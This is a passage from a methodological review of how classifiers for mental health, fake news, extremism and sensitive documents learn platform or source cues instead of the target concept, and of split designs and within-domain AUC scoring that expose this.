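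Platform cues may have helped even the classifier trained on diagnoses. Of the 88 patients, 73 (83%) shared Facebook data, compared with 32 of the 55 volunteers (58%). A classifier that only recognised Facebook would have an AUC of 0.62 on the whole group. That is well below 0.82, but the test was so small that the difference is within the margin of error.

De Choudhury, a co-author of the 2019 study, attributed the poor results on patients partly to researchers relying too heavily on online behaviour as a substitute for clinical assessment in a 2025 review, *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*. The reversed ranking supports this, because a change of platform alone would more likely push the AUC towards 0.5 than far below it.

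### The same people on Facebook and in text messages

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, kept the people and the labels fixed and changed only the platform. They recruited 120 adults who shared their Facebook posts and text messages and answered questionnaires on depression, stress and life satisfaction. They applied models trained on Facebook posts to both kinds of text and correlated the estimates with the questionnaire scores. In six of eight comparisons, the correlations for Facebook posts and text messages did not differ significantly.

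Such models should transfer better than forum-trained ones, because platform cues did not help predict who was depressed in their training data. Everyone in that data wrote on Facebook, and the labels came from questionnaires.

But the study is too small to rule out a loss. The correlation for depression fell from 0.36 to 0.29 with a model based on words, and from 0.25 to 0.08 with one based on RoBERTa. With 120 people, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.09, so even the second fall could be due to chance. Only the falls for age, from 0.68 to 0.45, and gender, from 91% to 80% accuracy, were significant. The models predict these traits best, so a loss is easiest to detect there. Some of the loss may also come from having less text, since the median participant wrote 12,800 words on Facebook and 3,607 in messages.

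Liu and colleagues also trained new models on one kind of text from the 120 people and tested them on the other. Some of these models did better across platforms than within one. For example, the correlation for depression was 0.32 for a model trained on messages and tested on Facebook, but 0.09 for one trained and tested on messages. This is probably because the researchers left the tested person out of the training data only when they tested within a platform. In the cross-platform test, the model had apparently trained on the same person's messages and questionnaire score.

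All these correlations are modest, and a larger study found a weaker one. In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, researchers trained a model on tweets from 1,006 people who had completed questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. On held-out participants, its estimates had a correlation of 0.16 with depression scores, explaining 2.5% of the variation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the model would pick the more depressed of two random people about 55% of the time. It predicted some of the other conditions at least as well as depression.

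## Which platform cues do models use, and how can one tell?

Platform cues range from an outlet's name in the first line of an article to small differences in how often writers use ordinary words. Cleaning removes the obvious cues, because a program can find and delete them without changing the text's meaning. Other cues are spread throughout the text or are part of its subject matter, and deleting them would also delete evidence that a classifier needs.

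### Cues that cleaning can reduce

Explicit markers, such as outlet names, bylines and boilerplate, are the easiest cues to find. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited ISOT, a popular fake news corpus with source labels. ISOT contains 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters, labeled real, and 23,481 articles from outlets flagged by fact-checkers, labeled fake. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, because Reuters reports usually open with a city and "(Reuters)".

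Satirical articles contain similar markers. In *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) suspected that satire classifiers learn to recognize the publication, such as The Onion or The Guardian, rather than satire itself. One of their German examples opens with "Erfurt (dpo)", which the satirical site Der Postillon uses to imitate a news agency. A search-and-replace rule can delete such a marker, but only after someone has noticed it.

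A platform's software and a publisher's templates also leave traces in the formatting. A reply on 4chan usually starts with two angle brackets and the number of the post it answers, while Reddit marks a quotation with a single bracket. Verma converted all text to lower case and replaced everything except letters and apostrophes with spaces. This removes such cues but keeps words that a template adds, such as "featured image" and "Getty images", which point to fake articles in ISOT.

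Length can reveal the source too. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained classifiers to separate sensitive from non-sensitive US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. The median sensitive cable has 276 words and the median non-sensitive one 64. Cutting every text to the same maximum length hides part of such a difference, but it discards text and leaves length differences among texts below the limit.

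Researchers can also create a length cue by accident. Yoder and colleagues may have done so when they removed posts of ten words or fewer from their supremacist corpus. If their neutral corpus kept such posts, the rule "ten words or fewer means not supremacist" always matches the source labels, although it has nothing to do with ideology.

Time period is a cue when the classes cover different dates. In ISOT, 2,926 fake articles date from outside the period that the real articles cover. Deleting the date field does not help much, because articles still mention the events and politicians of their time. Matching the classes by year, as Yoder and colleagues did where they could, works better.

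Classifiers can also use cues from individual authors. Suppose a Rampart moderator wrote 500 of the forum's 10,000 posts and ended each with the same motto. A random split puts some of those posts in training and some in the test set, so a classifier can label the test posts correctly by recognising the moderator. Deleting the motto still leaves the moderator's spelling and favourite phrases. Hasan and Saquer removed users who posted in both groups of subreddits, but this doesn't solve the problem, because someone who posted only in r/depression can still have posts on both sides of a random split. Keeping all of an author's posts on one side does solve it. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) does this in its author-disjoint evaluation of anxiety detection.

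### Topic and house style

Cleaning the text cannot remove topic differences between reliable and unreliable articles. In FakeNewsNet, a collection of articles from fact-checking websites, Zhou and colleagues found that the strongest signs of an unreliable article were mostly celebrity names, such as "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner". Fact-checkers who cover gossip tend to pick celebrity stories, so the names reflect which articles they chose. Deleting every name would leave the rest of the gossip vocabulary in place, so the researchers would have to add reliable articles about the same celebrities.

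In ISOT, topic alone can separate the two classes. Real articles have the subject label "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake articles have six other labels. A classifier given only the subject label had an F1 of 1.000.

House style is harder to isolate than topic because it consists of ordinary words. In ISOT, the strongest signs of a real article include "said" and weekday names, since Reuters attributes statements and dates events in a fixed way. When Verma deleted the 100 words with the largest weights and retrained the classifier, F1 fell from 0.981 to 0.960. Deleting 1,000 words still left F1 at 0.926, so removing any word list of reasonable length would not have hidden the publisher.

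### When slang belongs to the concept

Community slang is the hardest case, because a word can be typical of a forum and also express its ideology. On the incel forum that de Kock and colleagues studied, "going ER" refers to a mass murder, so a detector of incel extremism should use the phrase as a cue. A nickname for the forum's moderators is just as typical of the forum but expresses no ideology.

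A team can distinguish platform cues from supremacist language by reading posts from a single forum, but not by using source labels. Suppose the team reads 200 posts from the forum Rampart and finds that 80 are supremacist and 120 are not. Members call long-standing users "old bricks" and immigration "the flood".

| Phrase | In 80 supremacist posts | In 120 other posts | Share of posts with the phrase that are supremacist |
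|---|---|---|---|
| "old bricks" | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| "the flood" | 24 | 6 | 80% |

Of all 200 posts, 40% are supremacist, the same share as among the posts containing "old bricks", so that phrase carries no information about ideology within Rampart. It is a platform cue, and the team can mask it. "The flood" doubles the probability that a post is supremacist, so it should stay. Training on source labels treats the two phrases alike, because every Rampart post that contains either of them has a positive label.

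Keeping a phrase can cause errors, since its meaning can depend on who uses it. A classifier that relies on "the flood" would label a critic's post on Plaza supremacist even if the critic quoted the phrase to object to it. The opposite error is also likely, because members can avoid slang when they write elsewhere. Yoder and colleagues paraphrase a Stormfront user who advised others to get past moderators on other platforms by writing about defending white people without degrading anyone else. A classifier that had learned the ideology mainly through its slang and slurs would miss such posts.

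### Reading the words that a simple model relies on

The check that needs the least computation is to train a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. If the model uses logistic regression, researchers can sort the words by weight and check whether the strongest ones for each class relate to the concept. If the model scores close to a large network, the labels probably depend on shallow cues. Verma's 20 experiments with simple models took about twelve minutes in total on one ordinary processor.

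Zhou and colleagues ran this check on r/Fakeddit, a collection of about a million Reddit posts labelled by source. Logistic regression classified 86.91% of posts correctly, compared with 86.44% reported for models based on BERT. The words that most strongly predicted the reliable class included "psbattle", and those for the unreliable class included "colorized", "2018" and "mrw". "PsBattle" opens the titles in a subreddit where users compete to edit photographs, and "mrw" is short for "my reaction when". "Colorized" next to a recent year is probably a joke caption that presents a new picture as a historical one. These words identify subreddits and their running jokes but don't help judge whether a claim is true.

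A bag-of-words model can score close to a neural network without using platform cues, because words are sometimes all the evidence a task needs. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) trained classifiers to assign French news articles to one of seven desks, such as sport, politics or culture. A bag-of-words model reached a macro-F1 (the F1 averaged over the classes) of 0.812, not far below the best network's 0.847. One would expect this if words such as "football" and "festival" identify a desk. A close score is therefore a reason to suspect platform cues, but confirming them requires checking which words the model relies on.

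A harmless-looking word list does not guarantee that a classifier relies on content either. Zainab and colleagues read the 15 strongest words per class after cleaning their cables, found only generic English words, and took this as confirmation that classifiers must now rely on content. But "said" is also generic English, and in ISOT it helps to identify Reuters. A model that uses generic words could be detecting sensitive content or the style of a certain type of cable. The list also describes only the logistic regression model, and a neural network may use features that logistic regression cannot represent.

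Training on a small sample is another useful test. In ISOT, 543 labelled articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933. Judging whether news is true normally requires outside evidence, so a classifier that needs so few examples has probably learned something easier.

### Scoring length and other single facts

One can also train a classifier on a single fact about each text, such as its word count, date or subject label. That classifier's score shows how much a model could gain from that fact alone. If the full classifier scores about the same, its score is weak evidence that it uses anything more than that fact.

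Zainab and colleagues ran this check on their cables and report that length alone gave a substantially lower accuracy than any of their models. They don't give the figure, which matters because the median lengths are so far apart. As a rough estimate, if the logarithm of the word count were normally distributed in each class with a standard deviation of 1, a rule that calls every cable above about 133 words sensitive would have a balanced accuracy of 77%. Their bag-of-words model scored 86%, so much of its lead over guessing could come from length or from features correlated with it.

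Length may still be a legitimate clue, since a long cable has more room for sensitive material. Researchers can find out how much a classifier depends on length by evaluating it separately on groups of texts of similar length. A weak effect of length alone doesn't rule out reliance on platform cues, because many weak cues can add up to a strong one.

### Removing markers and retraining

If researchers know what the markers look like, they can delete them from all texts, train the same model again and compare the scores. Zainab and colleagues deleted three kinds of marker from the cables:

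- codes at the start of a paragraph, such as "(C)" for confidential or "(S)" for secret
- sentences that state the classification, such as "this cable is classified SECRET"
- repeated distribution notices, such as "Not for Internet Distribution"

The cleaning left ordinary uses of the same vocabulary in place, for example in a cable about nuclear confidentiality agreements. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 99.0% on the raw cables and 86.26% on the cleaned ones. These are not source labels, since officials classified each cable, but here too the classifier could get the answer from the text.

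Deleting the markers may not be the only cause of the drop in score. The first score comes from the raw collection and the second from a cleaned sample of 16,000 cables with nearly equal classes, and Zainab and colleagues don't state that both used the same cables. A controlled comparison would keep the texts and the split fixed and change only the markers.

In ISOT, deleting every mention of Reuters lowered F1 by only 0.49 points, although the word almost perfectly identifies the real articles. The original classifier may still have relied on the word, because a retrained model could use substitutes such as "said" and the weekdays. A large fall after retraining therefore shows that the deleted markers mattered and that nothing else in the text could fully replace them. A small fall can mean that the markers didn't matter, or that the text contains many other cues.

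Verma also removed duplicates. In the uncleaned corpus, 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set, so a model could classify them correctly from memory. Removing both the duplicates and the agency's name reduced F1 from 0.994 to 0.981, which is still far too high for a program that cannot check facts.

### Predicting the platform and shuffling its label

Researchers can measure how recognisable the platforms are even when nobody knows what the cues look like. They train the network on the same texts, but to predict each text's platform instead of its original label. Baly and colleagues did this with the AllSides articles after deleting author and outlet names. BERT predicted the right outlet out of 73 for 80.12% of the articles, compared with 10.21% for always choosing the most common outlet. Its macro-F1 was only 59.72%, so it identified some outlets much better than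 others, probably those with more articles.

Domains differ in the concept as well as in style, so part of such a score can be legitimate. Ideology alone would partly distinguish posts from Rampart and Plaza. For the AllSides articles, political leaning alone could identify the outlet at most 30.6% of the time. A program given only an article's left, centre or right label could do no better than name the most common outlet in each group, and no outlet has more than 10.21% of the articles. The rest of BERT's 80% must come from topic, style or leftover markers.

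Domains are easier to tell apart when there are few of them. *Style-News* (2024), a study of machine-generated fake news, includes a classifier that distinguished CNN articles from Daily Mail articles without error. The test is most informative when the network has to distinguish domains with the same source label, such as two supremacist forums, because the network can't use the label to tell them apart.

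In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the site labels in their news collection among the sites, so that a site's label was unrelated to its reliability. All articles from one site still shared a label. They trained and tested on a random split as before. A model that judged reliability perfectly would score about 50% on average, so only a model that recognises sites can do well. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

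| Model | Text it reads | True site labels | Shuffled site labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | title | 77.45 | 66.29 |
| RoBERTa | title | 85.22 | 74.37 |
| RoBERTa | title and article | 96.94 | 95.04 |

RoBERTa learned arbitrary labels almost as well as true ones from the full article, but with titles alone, both models lost about 11 points. True labels are easier to learn because sites with the same label often resemble each other, which may reflect reliability or just a shared subject or style.

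To test for platform cues, one must shuffle the labels site by site. Verma shuffled the ISOT labels article by article, which left no pattern to learn, and the ROC AUC fell to 0.497. This confirms that the code doesn't leak the labels, but it doesn't show whether the model uses platform cues.

Both experiments show that a network can use the platform, but not that a particular classifier does. Outlet prediction trains a separate network for a different task. In the shuffled experiment, a network can score well only by recognising sites, whereas with true labels it could also learn something about reliability. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the similar scores that their models bypass the real task. That is a reasonable guess, and the fall in accuracy on unseen sites supports it, but two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

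Sobhy's news-desk classifier illustrates how a model may be able to recognise outlets without relying on them. The 13 outlets in its training data are probably about as recognisable as those on AllSides, but nearly every outlet has articles from all seven desks, so knowing the outlet gives little help with the label. The best classifier's macro-F1 was 0.847 on the outlets it had trained on and 0.799 on four new ones. Le Monde supplied 37.8% of the articles, but when Sobhy cut its share to that of the next-largest outlet and retrained the classifier, the score on the new outlets hardly changed, at 0.802.

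These experiments are more conclusive when the network fails than when it succeeds. If a network can neither predict the domain nor learn shuffled labels, the same kind of network is unlikely to get a high score on source labels by using platform cues.

### Comparing the score with the ceiling

A balanced accuracy clearly above the ceiling derived earlier, 1 − (α + β)/2, is evidence that a classifier does use platform cues.

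A first version of the test doesn't require reading any articles. The formula implies that a classifier without platform cues can reach a balanced accuracy of S only if α + β is at most 2 × (1 − S). For RoBERTa's 96.94% on the news sites, where the classes were equally large, α + β would have to be at most 0.061. For the balanced accuracy of 0.991 that Verma's best simple model reached on ISOT, it would have to be at most 0.018, so fewer than 2% of the articles from the flagged outlets could be accurate, even if Reuters never made a mistake. Faye and colleagues describe readers of French propaganda outlets who found false information in at most 30% of the articles, so it is hard to believe that more than 98% of the articles from ISOT's flagged outlets are false.

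The full version requires someone to read a random sample from each side. If the team reads 100 posts from each platform and finds 60 mislabeled on Rampart and 1 on Plaza, it would estimate the ceiling at 0.695. The sampling error is about 0.05 either way, so the true ceiling is probably between 0.65 and 0.75. Model A's score of 0.98 is far above that range, so 200 posts are enough to establish that the model uses platform cues. The team would have to read more posts to judge a score of 0.74, which falls within the range.

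The ceiling also depends on how the concept is defined. Only 7.1% of the posts in the Rieger set, one of Yoder and colleagues' test sets, are white supremacist. If a team labelled all posts from communities such as 4chan positive, α would be about 0.93 and the ceiling about 0.54, even if the negative class contained no white supremacist posts. But that test set uses a narrow definition and leaves out posts that were only hate speech. A broader definition would give a lower α and a higher ceiling, so whoever reads the sample has to apply the definition that the classifier is meant to learn.

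The check is weak when the source labels are nearly always right. On AllSides, a perfect judge of the articles would match about 97% of the outlet labels. BERT passes the check because it scored well below that on familiar outlets, but its score collapsed on new outlets, which shows how heavily it relied on recognising the familiar ones.

### Masking and attribution

Researchers have to test a trained classifier itself to learn which cues it uses. In masking, they blank out a suspected cue in the test texts and count how many of the classifier's answers change. Because they don't retrain the model, it cannot switch to a substitute. If blanking out "Reuters" changed many of an ISOT classifier's answers, that would show the classifier uses the word, even though a retrained one can do without it. Researchers can also swap cues, for example by putting a laptop thread from Plaza into Rampart's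 quotation layout. If the answer changes from neutral to supremacist, the layout caused the change, because nothing else in the post is different.

Sobhy masked bylines, section headings and web addresses in 199 articles, and no class's F1 changed. But the masking rules matched only four tokens, so the result mainly shows that such markers are rare in this corpus. Masking tests only the cues that someone has thought of. It can also produce texts unlike anything in the training data, and the model's prediction may then change because of the gap rather than the loss of the cue.

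The opposite intervention changes the concept and keeps the style. *SoK* (2023), a study of machine learning for misinformation detection, tested a classifier whose true training articles all came from Reuters. The researchers took 100 articles each from Reuters and the New York Times, then changed names, negated verbs and altered statistics while preserving the style. Accuracy was 0.727 on the original Reuters articles, 0.673 on the original Times articles and about 0.50 on each altered set, which is no better than guessing. With 100 articles per set, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Nothing in the text shows that an altered statistic is false, so the classifier had little chance of spotting one. This is a reason to doubt that its score on the original articles measured truthfulness.

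Attribution gives each token a share of the credit for the model's answer, so nobody has to name the suspects in advance. Sobhy used a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a blank input and moves in small steps, here 50, to the real text. At each step it measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a small change in each part of the input:

credit for part i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average over the steps of ∂F/∂xᵢ

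Here x is the text as numerical input to the network, b is the blank input, and F is the score for the class. The credits add up to the difference between the scores for the text and the blank input, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps.

Sobhy added up the credits by class over the same 199 articles and listed the ten strongest tokens for each class. The sport list included "football", "match" and "psg", the Paris football club, and the politics list included "président" and "macron". No outlet's name or section heading appeared in any list.

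This result is encouraging, but the method could easily have missed an outlet cue. With 199 articles, 13 outlets and seven classes, there are about two articles per outlet in each class, so a word typical of one outlet would have to rank above words that occur in articles from all of them. Listing the strongest tokens separately for each outlet would make such a word more likely to appear. Top-ten lists are also poorly suited to detecting house style. The ISOT classifier still had an F1 of 0.926 without its 1,000 strongest words, and a cue spread across so many words may not put any single suspicious one near the top.

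## What does each kind of test measure?

A classifier's score depends on where the test labels come from and which texts the test compares. Model A, which recognises the platform and ignores what a post is about, scores 0.98 on source labels. On correct labels, its ROC AUC is 0.79 across Rampart and Plaza but 0.5 within each platform. All three scores are calculated correctly, but only the within-platform AUC shows that Model A can't detect the ideology.

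### Splits that use only source labels

Unlike a source-disjoint split, a random split with source labels rewards a classifier for memorising its training platforms. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the difference for classifiers that detect malicious instructions to language models. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the answer right. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn. On five datasets that contain both classes, the gap was 12.5 points, so single-class datasets can't be the only cause.

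But the 0.912 is hard to interpret. Fomin trained a separate classifier for each left-out dataset and pooled their scores, and a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for two different classifiers. For the single-class datasets, accuracy is the only alternative, because an AUC needs both classes.

A source-disjoint split also leaves two problems if the test labels are source labels. Every laptop thread on the held-out forum is still mislabeled, and domains of the same class may share cues. For example, if Rampart and the held-out supremacist forum run the same software and the neutral sites don't, the layout of a quotation still predicts the label.

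### Authors, threads and dates

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a guide written mainly for biomedical researchers, recommends first deciding what will be new when people use the model, then splitting the data by that unit. If moderators will run a classifier on next month's Rampart posts, the threads and dates will be new, but many of the people posting won't be. On a different forum, nearly everything will be new.

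Posts by the same author are not independent examples. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 short brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent examples if the claim is about new people. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls data leakage the most common cause of inflated results, and lists splitting a group's data across training and test sets as one form of it. A source-disjoint split can still put the same author in both sets, because people post on more than one platform. Where user names or writing samples make it possible to identify these authors, a team should remove them.

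Replies in a thread often quote the post they answer. If the quoted post is in the training set and the reply is in the test set, the classifier has already been trained on part of the test text together with its label. Keeping each thread entirely in one set prevents this.

Dates matter because many sources cover the same event. Zhou and colleagues found more than 100 articles from over 60 sources about the trade agreement between the US, Canada and Mexico within two days. A random split puts such articles in both the training and test sets. Their classifiers held up on later months, but they warn that a stronger model, or an event as large as COVID-19, might change that. They recommend splitting by site and date together.

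Source-disjoint results also vary widely with the choice of held-out domains, as in Zhou and colleagues' news experiments. A team should therefore repeat the split with different domains and report every result. With three supremacist and three neutral platforms, leaving out one of each gives nine tests. These tests share most of their training data, so the standard deviation of their scores describes the spread between tests and is not a confidence interval.

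Repeating a random split may produce very similar scores each time, but every repetition has the same platforms in both the training and test sets. Baygin and colleagues stress that repetition can't correct a split made by the wrong unit.

### Why manual labels are not enough when scores are pooled

Suppose people have read and correctly labelled all 20,000 posts from Rampart and Plaza. Model A flags 95.7% of the 4,100 supremacist posts and 38.2% of the 15,900 others. For a classifier that gives only yes or no answers, the AUC is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it does not flag, here (0.957 + 0.618)/2 = 0.79. Many researchers would call that a decent result.

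The AUC compares every supremacist post with every other post, including posts from the other platform. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, split the comparisons by domain:

pooled AUC = sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ

Here AUCᵢⱼ is the probability that a positive text from domain i ranks above a negative text from domain j, and wᵢⱼ is the share of all comparisons that are of this kind. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of label bias in medical data, had already given the formula for two groups. For Model A the parts are:

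| Supremacist post from | Other post from | Share of comparisons | Model A's AUC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rampart | Rampart | 36.8% | 0.50 | 0.184 |
| Rampart | Plaza | 60.7% | 0.98 | 0.595 |
| Plaza | Rampart | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| Plaza | Plaza | 1.5% | 0.50 | 0.008 |

The contributions add up to 0.787. About three fifths of the comparisons are between a supremacist post from Rampart and a harmless one from Plaza, and Model A gets 98% of these right just by recognising the platforms. It gets almost all of the reverse comparisons wrong, but they make up less than 1% of all comparisons.

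The result depends on the share of supremacist posts on each platform. If the test set had 100 supremacist and 100 other posts from each platform, each row would have a weight of 25%, and Model A's pooled AUC would be 0.5. Recognising the platform therefore doesn't raise the pooled AUC when the shares are equal, which is rare in a random sample from real platforms.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case of this kind in hospital data. A network was trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The labels came from the radiology reports, not from the hospital's name. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861. The network had a pooled AUC of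 0.931, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

Zech and colleagues then varied how much the share of pneumonia differed between the two hospitals, while keeping the overall share at 5%. When one hospital had about ten times as much pneumonia as the other, the network's pooled AUC was higher than when both had the same share. There was no such gain at a third hospital system, in Indiana. A separate network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, so the pneumonia network could easily have used hospital cues to predict pneumonia.

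Pooling can also make a good detector look bad. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks texts perfectly within every group but places each group's scores at a different level. If K groups are equally large and half the texts in each are positive, the pooled AUC is 1/2 + 1/(2K). With ten groups, that is 0.55, barely above chance.

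The choice between two classifiers can therefore depend on how many texts the test set has from each domain. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method did better than the other on every task but worse on some mixture of the four.

### Computing and reporting scores within each domain

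A within-domain AUC uses only comparisons between a positive and a negative text from the same domain. The team computes one for each domain, with a confidence interval. The bootstrap is a simple way to get the interval. The team randomly draws as many posts as the domain has labelled, with replacement, and computes the AUC on that sample. It repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. If some authors wrote several posts, the team should draw authors instead of posts.

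The intervals can change how one reads a score. Pall and Yadav report an AUC of 0.522 for RoBERTa detecting stress on Twitter, with an interval from 0.492 to 0.551. The interval includes 0.5, so the model may be no better than chance at that task.

There are two reasonable ways to average the domains. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (Meisner, Parikh and Kerr, 2019) uses the centre-adjusted AUC, which weights each medical centre by its share of all positive cases. For forums, this is the probability that a random supremacist post ranks above a random other post from the same forum. The second is a simple mean, which weights every domain equally.

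The two averages can be far apart. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.85 on Rampart and 0.60 on Plaza, the simple mean is 0.725, but the weighted average is 0.844 because Rampart has 4,000 of the 4,100 supremacist posts. A report should state which average it uses, since the weighted average describes the typical supremacist post and the simple mean describes the typical platform.

An average also doesn't show how much results vary across centres. Meisner and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests, one averaging 0.70 and ranging from 0.55 to 0.85, and the other averaging 0.68 and ranging from 0.64 to 0.72. Someone using a test at a new centre may well prefer the second.

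*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical research, recommends plotting each domain's score with its interval and then using a random-effects model, which allows the true score to differ between domains. Researchers can use this model to calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the score on a new domain is likely to fall.

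This range can be much wider than the interval for the average. Suppose a classifier's AUCs on five platforms are 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.65. Their mean is 0.77, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the mean is about 0.67 to 0.87. The prediction interval for a sixth platform runs from 0.52 to 1, the maximum AUC. These five scores are enough to conclude that the classifier works on average, but not that it will work on a sixth platform.

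#### Domains with few positives

The rarer class limits the precision of an AUC. By the usual approximation, an AUC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.06 with 100 positives and 100 negatives. With the 10 positives and 990 negatives expected in 1,000 random Plaza posts, the margin is about 0.17. The medical guideline suggests at least 100 texts of each class, preferably with more than 200 positives, and warns that small samples become a problem when researchers score each domain separately.

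A team can still use a domain with ten positives, but it should report that count and the wide confidence interval. It should also rely on the weighted average, where the domain's small weight limits the noise it adds, because a simple mean would count the domain as much as one with 1,000 positives. Merging small domains would bring back comparisons between domains, so it is better to add up only the same-domain comparisons. If a domain has no positives, its AUC is undefined and the team can report only the false alarm rate.

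#### Why scores differ between domains

A lower AUC on Plaza may reflect a harder mix of posts rather than worse handling of the same post. Plaza's moderators may delete openly supremacist posts, leaving only veiled ones, which are harder to detect on any platform. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that scores for separate groups can mislead when selection has shaped the data, unless researchers state how the selection worked. They suggest weighted estimates as one remedy. The team could weight the posts so that both platforms have the same mix of open and veiled ones before comparing scores.

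### Which test fits which use

A matched-domain test covers a single platform, which may have been part of the training data. An unseen-domain test measures how well a classifier works on a platform absent from its training data. A classifier that relies on Rampart's phrase "the flood" for immigration could do well on Rampart but fail on a forum where nobody uses the phrase.

The strictest design leaves one platform out of training, then scores the classifier on manually labeled texts from that platform. If the score is low, the team also needs the score within a training platform to tell whether the classifier never learned the concept or learned it in a form that doesn't transfer.

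The X-ray study shows why both kinds of test are useful. The network's AUC fell from 0.931 on pooled images from its training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana. Most of this apparent loss comes from the inflated pooled score, since the AUCs within the training hospitals were only 0.805 and 0.733. The Indiana result is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

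A held-out dataset can come from a platform that is already in the training data. In the transfer tests by Yoder and colleagues, the source-labelled corpus already contained tweets and 4chan posts. For the models that used this corpus, the tests on tweets and forum posts measure transfer to new labels and new posts, and only the offline propaganda quotes are a new kind of source.

#### Measuring how common the ideology is on one platform

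This use needs a matched-domain test on that platform. An AUC is not enough, because the estimate depends on the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f at the chosen cut-off. The cut-off itself should come from separate validation posts. If p is the true share of supremacist posts, then:

share of posts flagged = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

p = (share of posts flagged − f)/(1 − m − f)

Suppose 1% of the posts on Plaza are supremacist, and a classifier misses 20% of them and flags 15% of the others. It then flags 15.65% of all posts. The second formula recovers the 1%, but only if the team knows f very precisely. If the team had measured f as 14%, the estimate would be 2.5%. Error rates borrowed from another platform could easily be off by more than one percentage point.

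#### Comparing platforms

Comparing how common supremacist posts are on two platforms requires knowing the classifier's error rates on each. Suppose 5% of posts on both Plaza and Rampart are supremacist and the classifier misses 20% of them on each platform, but it flags 2% of the harmless posts on Plaza and 10% of those on Rampart. It will flag 5.9% of all posts on Plaza and 13.5% on Rampart, so supremacist posts will appear more than twice as common on Rampart.

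The AUC within each platform can't reveal this error, because it doesn't depend on the level of a platform's scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues recommend averaging within-group AUCs when people use the ranking only within each group, and using the pooled AUC when one score has to rank texts across groups. But reporting the pooled AUC alone can hide errors. Model A's pooled AUC is 0.79, although its AUC for supremacist Plaza posts against harmless Rampart posts is 0.02. Reporting the four separate AUCs is safer.

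Converting each score to its rank within its own platform gives both platforms the same distribution of scores. In the uncertainty study, this removed all 66 reversals. But it is the wrong correction for comparing platforms, because it also removes any real difference in how common the ideology is.

#### Using the classifier on a new platform

The relevant evidence is the classifier's score on several platforms absent from training, with a prediction interval. Baygin and colleagues warn that leaving out one site at a time gives very uncertain results when there are few sites. A human-labelled sample of posts from the new platform is more informative than any such forecast. Once the classifier is running there, the use becomes one of the two above.

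### Other kinds of text and constructed sentences

Some tests use text from outside online platforms, such as the propaganda quotes that Yoder and colleagues used. These quotes have no reply markers, threads or forum slang about moderators, so a classifier can't score well by recognising these features. It could still score well by recognising the subject matter. The AUC also depends on comparisons with only 143 quotes that are not white supremacist.

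A low score on a different kind of text is harder to interpret than a high one. Length, vocabulary and purpose change along with the platform, and the labels may follow a different definition, as in Pall and Yadav's tests. Comparing texts of similar length, labelled under one definition, would rule out length and definition as causes.

Short constructed sentences, such as those in HateCheck, test one rule at a time. If two sentences differ only in the attitude they express, a classifier that gives both the same answer isn't using attitude to classify them. No natural dataset offers this control, and the constructed sentences don't come from any platform.

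Scores on a test suite are weak evidence of how often a classifier makes errors in practice. A classifier might fail on every negated sentence in the suite and still make few mistakes on a forum where people rarely write such sentences. It might also do well on the suite but make many mistakes on real forums, where supremacist writing is often longer and more indirect than a test sentence.

The table assumes that the researchers score the unseen domain within itself, using manual labels.

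| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, source labels | A classifier that can't even tell the platforms apart | Platform cues and wrong labels |
| Source-disjoint split, source labels | Memorised domains | Wrong labels, and cues that several domains of the same class share |
| Manual labels, pooled over domains | A classifier that has learned the errors in the source labels, if that lowers its pooled score | Platform cues, when the share of positives differs between domains |
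| Matched-domain test | A classifier that recognises the platform but not the concept | Failure on other platforms, and confusion of the concept with its topic |
| Training without one domain and testing on it | Knowledge that doesn't carry over to a new platform | The cause of a low score, and the range of results if there are few domains |
| A different kind of text | Dependence on the layout and habits of online platforms | Whether a low score comes from platform cues, length or genre |
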